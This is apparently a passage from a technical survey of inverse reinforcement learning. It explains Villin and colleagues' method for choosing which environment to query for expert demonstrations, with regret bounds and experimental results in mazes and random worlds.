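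Hao and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. The learner had 25,000 episodes from the target and, in the hardest setting, 2,500 from the source. When the target policy was least random, the joint method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, so it predicted much better how patients would fare under its policy. It hardly improved their treatment, however, as regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

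### Choosing which environment to query

Changing the environment is often easier than collecting a demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's mass but needs a skilled operator for every recording. Villin and colleagues ask which environment from a finite list the learner should use for the next demonstration. They assume a soft-optimal expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features.

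Their method describes each environment P by an information matrix H(P). For a small change v in the weights, the number v · H(P)v measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in P would react. It is zero if v is a shaping term there, or changes the reward only in states the expert can't reach. The larger it is, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs to measure the reward in that direction. Adding up the matrices from all past rounds gives the total information H. The gain from P is then

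g(P) = max over v of [ v · H(P)v / v · Hv ].

Suppose there are two weights. Each round in environment A gives one unit of information about the first, and each round in environment B gives one unit about the second. After nine rounds in A and one in B, the gain from A is 1/9 and the gain from B is 1, so the learner should query B.

The same number also limits regret. Villin and colleagues prove that the regret of the learned reward in P is at most g(P) times a factor that depends on the noise in the demonstrations. The environment with the largest gain is therefore also the one where the guarantee is weakest. But the matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the learner first needs a rough estimate of it. This gives a rule with two phases:

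1. Query the environments in rotation until the estimate is reliable.
2. From then on, compute the gains with the current estimate and query the environment with the largest.

After n rounds, the regret bound for every listed environment is proportional to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Errors in the weights shrink only as 1/√n, but a soft-optimal agent's regret grows with the square of the error, because a small deviation from the best policy causes almost no loss. The number of listed environments affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner only rotates through the environments, the bound grows with their number, because the learner keeps returning to environments that provide no new information.

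In an environment outside the list, regret has a second part, which comes from reward directions that affect behaviour there but in none of the listed environments. In the two-state example, if the list contained only the source environment, the difference between (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −18, 2, 2) would be such a direction. Reducing this part of the regret requires a better list of environments, since more demonstrations from the same ones have no effect on it. An expert that doesn't quite fit the assumed model adds another permanent error, proportional to the expert's own regret.

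With the experiments' settings, the theory requires a first phase of at least tens of billions of rounds, but the experiments had only 100 rounds. Villin and colleagues call this requirement conservative and used a third of the rounds for rotation instead. They also tried a version with no first phase.

### Mazes and random worlds

The version with no first phase did best. One test used 100 mazes of 49 cells each, in which an expert looks for one of three goals. After 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose itself, the learner's worst regret across all the mazes was as low as after 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in rotation. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. These mazes are informative because when a soft-optimal expert wanders evenly through one, it shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

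In another test, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, showed it 100 demonstrations, and measured its worst regret over 1,000 new environments. They controlled the second principal angle to build two kinds of list of environments. In one, all pairs were meant to be about equally different, and in the other, some pairs were much more different than others. All regrets in the table are multiplied by 100.

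| Method | Equally different | Unequally different |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Two-phase rule | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments (2024) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Choosing environments well mattered mainly for the second kind of list, where rotating through ten environments was barely better than copying a policy from one. The angles alone do not predict these results, since the average second angle was about 33 degrees in the lists that led to high regret and less than 2 degrees in the others. Angles between pairs of environments don't measure how much ten environments together determine about the reward, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had noted that their bound may be loose for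 more than two environments.

In the last two rows, a reward learned from one environment did worse than plain imitation for both kinds of list, by much more than the statistical error. This contradicts the usual argument for learning a reward, that it transfers better than a policy. The likely reason is the arbitrary choice within the feasible set. The algorithm starts from a reward of zero and never changes it in directions that the demonstrations leave undetermined, so it fixes the shaping term without any evidence. Under new dynamics, the planner then optimizes the resulting reward as if it were a real preference. A copied policy can also be wrong in a new environment, but following it doesn't involve optimizing a spurious reward.

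Imitation is not always safer than learning a reward. In the 2021 grid experiment by Metelli and colleagues, a reward learned from one environment transferred better than a copied policy, but the reward depended only on the state, which removed much of the ambiguity. In Villin and colleagues' random worlds, where every state-action pair had its own reward, a learned reward clearly beat copying only when the demonstrations came from several environments that together revealed enough about the reward.

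All of these experiments used environments small enough for a computer to list every state and compute the optimal policy exactly. Villin and colleagues' method must compute a new optimal policy for every environment on its list each time it updates the reward, and its guarantees cover only rewards that are linear in known features. For larger problems, they suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features, but they have not tested this.
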